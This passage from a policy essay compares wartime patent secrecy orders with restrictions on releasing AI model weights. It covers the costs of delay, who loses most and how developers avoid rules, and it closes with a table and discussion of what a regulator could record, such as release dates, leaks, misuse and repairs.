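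Secrecy may also harm the organisation that keeps the secret. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) estimates that when the amount of outside research building on a company's published science doubles, the company's chance of later patenting rises from about 30% to 37%. This estimate applies to scientific papers, which an AI developer can publish without releasing weights. But if outsiders improve an open model in ways its developer can use, withholding the weights deprives the developer of those improvements too.

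### What carries over to AI

The size of these losses doesn't indicate how much is lost when a developer withholds an AI model. A secrecy order could keep almost everybody from using an invention, whereas people can often still use a withheld model through a hosted service and download a somewhat weaker one. Research that needs the weights, such as studying a model's internal workings, is closer to the patent case.

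AI also develops faster. A delay of 2.5 years slowed work on a radar component, but it would make most AI models obsolete before release. In the second patent study, secrecy orders of less than a year made no difference because the patents would have been unpublished anyway. But a developer can publish weights on the day it finishes testing them, so every month of restriction delays release, and even a short restriction could do harm.

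The patent evidence is a better guide to who a restriction will hurt. Small firms and outsiders suffered most from secrecy, while contractors had permission to share and a customer to sell to. Vetted access to AI models would probably favour large, well-connected institutions in the same way. Gross notes that established firms can gain from secrecy because it slows their competitors. Officials should therefore be wary of judging a restriction by how few complaints they hear from the biggest developers.

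AI developers would avoid restrictions in new ways. They might publish from another country, release a model before a new rule applies, or stop testing for a hazard so that they have nothing to report. But some avoidance would be welcome. If a restriction led developers to leave dangerous virology out of their training data, it would have achieved its purpose. When companies left radar, by contrast, the government lost work it wanted them to continue.

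AI is also unlikely to have an event like an armistice that ends most restrictions on one day. Officials will probably lift them one at a time, as each danger passes, so the models they withhold longest will tend to be the most dangerous. A researcher who later compared long restrictions with short ones couldn't tell whether a difference came from the length of the restriction or the danger of the model. Because weights can be copied instantly, one leak can end the protection early, so the official dates may be a poor measure of how long the weights were actually out of reach.

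### What a regulator should record

Gross could do his study only because several agencies had kept their forms, and he still couldn't identify a quarter of the orders. An AI regulator should decide what to record before it imposes its first restriction.

| Subject | What to record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Models reviewed | Test results and reasons for every decision, including clearances | Whether the standard changes over time |
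| Releases delayed | The planned release date, filed before the review, and the actual date | How much time the restriction cost |
| Research lost | Requests for access, refusals, waiting times and what applicants did instead | Which work stopped and who lost most |
| Avoidance | Developers that stop submitting models, move releases abroad or drop a test | Whether the rule is driving work out of sight |
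| Equivalents published elsewhere | Results of the same hazard tests on each strong new open model | When the restriction stopped adding protection |
| Leaks | When and where copies of the weights appeared | Whether the restriction was still working |
| Misuse observed | Blocked requests to the hosted version, and attacks where investigators can identify the model | Whether attackers want the capability and where they get it |
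| Defences built | Repairs finished and safeguards in use, by date | Whether anyone used the extra time |

The most important records are dates. Suppose a regulator withholds a model with strong hacking skills for six months, and an equally capable open model appears after four. The public went without the model for six months but was protected for at most four. If software companies made 70% of the urgent repairs in the first two months and none after that, the last two months of protection achieved little. With these records, a regulator could set a shorter term next time or press the companies to finish the repairs.

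Data on misuse are harder to interpret. Blocked requests may fall because attackers have lost interest or because they have moved to another model. Reported attacks may rise because investigators have become better at spotting the use of AI. A regulator could reduce the effect of better detection on the figures by having the same team examine a random sample of serious incidents every quarter, using the same method. It should also record the cases in which investigators couldn't identify the model, which may be most of them.

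Counting disasters won't work when they are very rare. In the earlier worked example, releasing a model added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly attack. Even if the model were public, there would be a 99.5% chance of getting through five years without an extra attack. Five years without one would therefore be almost no evidence of whether withholding the model had been right. The regulator would have to judge the restriction by things it can observe, such as whether novices using the model get further in supervised laboratory tasks with harmless materials, and how much of the DNA supply is now screened by companies.

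Small samples also make it hard to measure what a restriction cost. Gross studied thousands of secret patents and still had wide margins of error, while an AI regulator might decide a few dozen cases a year. It would learn more from a careful history of each case than from averages. Before each decision, officials should write down what they expect to happen, including when they expect an equivalent open model to appear. Someone outside the agency can then compare the forecasts with what happened.

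Regulators can sometimes deliberately create the kind of comparison that Gross got by accident when the war ended. If 200 qualified laboratories apply to study a withheld model but only 100 can be admitted at first, the regulator could choose them by lottery and admit the rest six months later. Comparing the two groups' discoveries during those six months would give a fair estimate of how much the wait held back research. It wouldn't measure the value of releasing the weights to everyone, and the laboratories that lost the draw could reasonably object. But some laboratories would have to wait under any system, and a lottery wouldn't favour those with government contacts.
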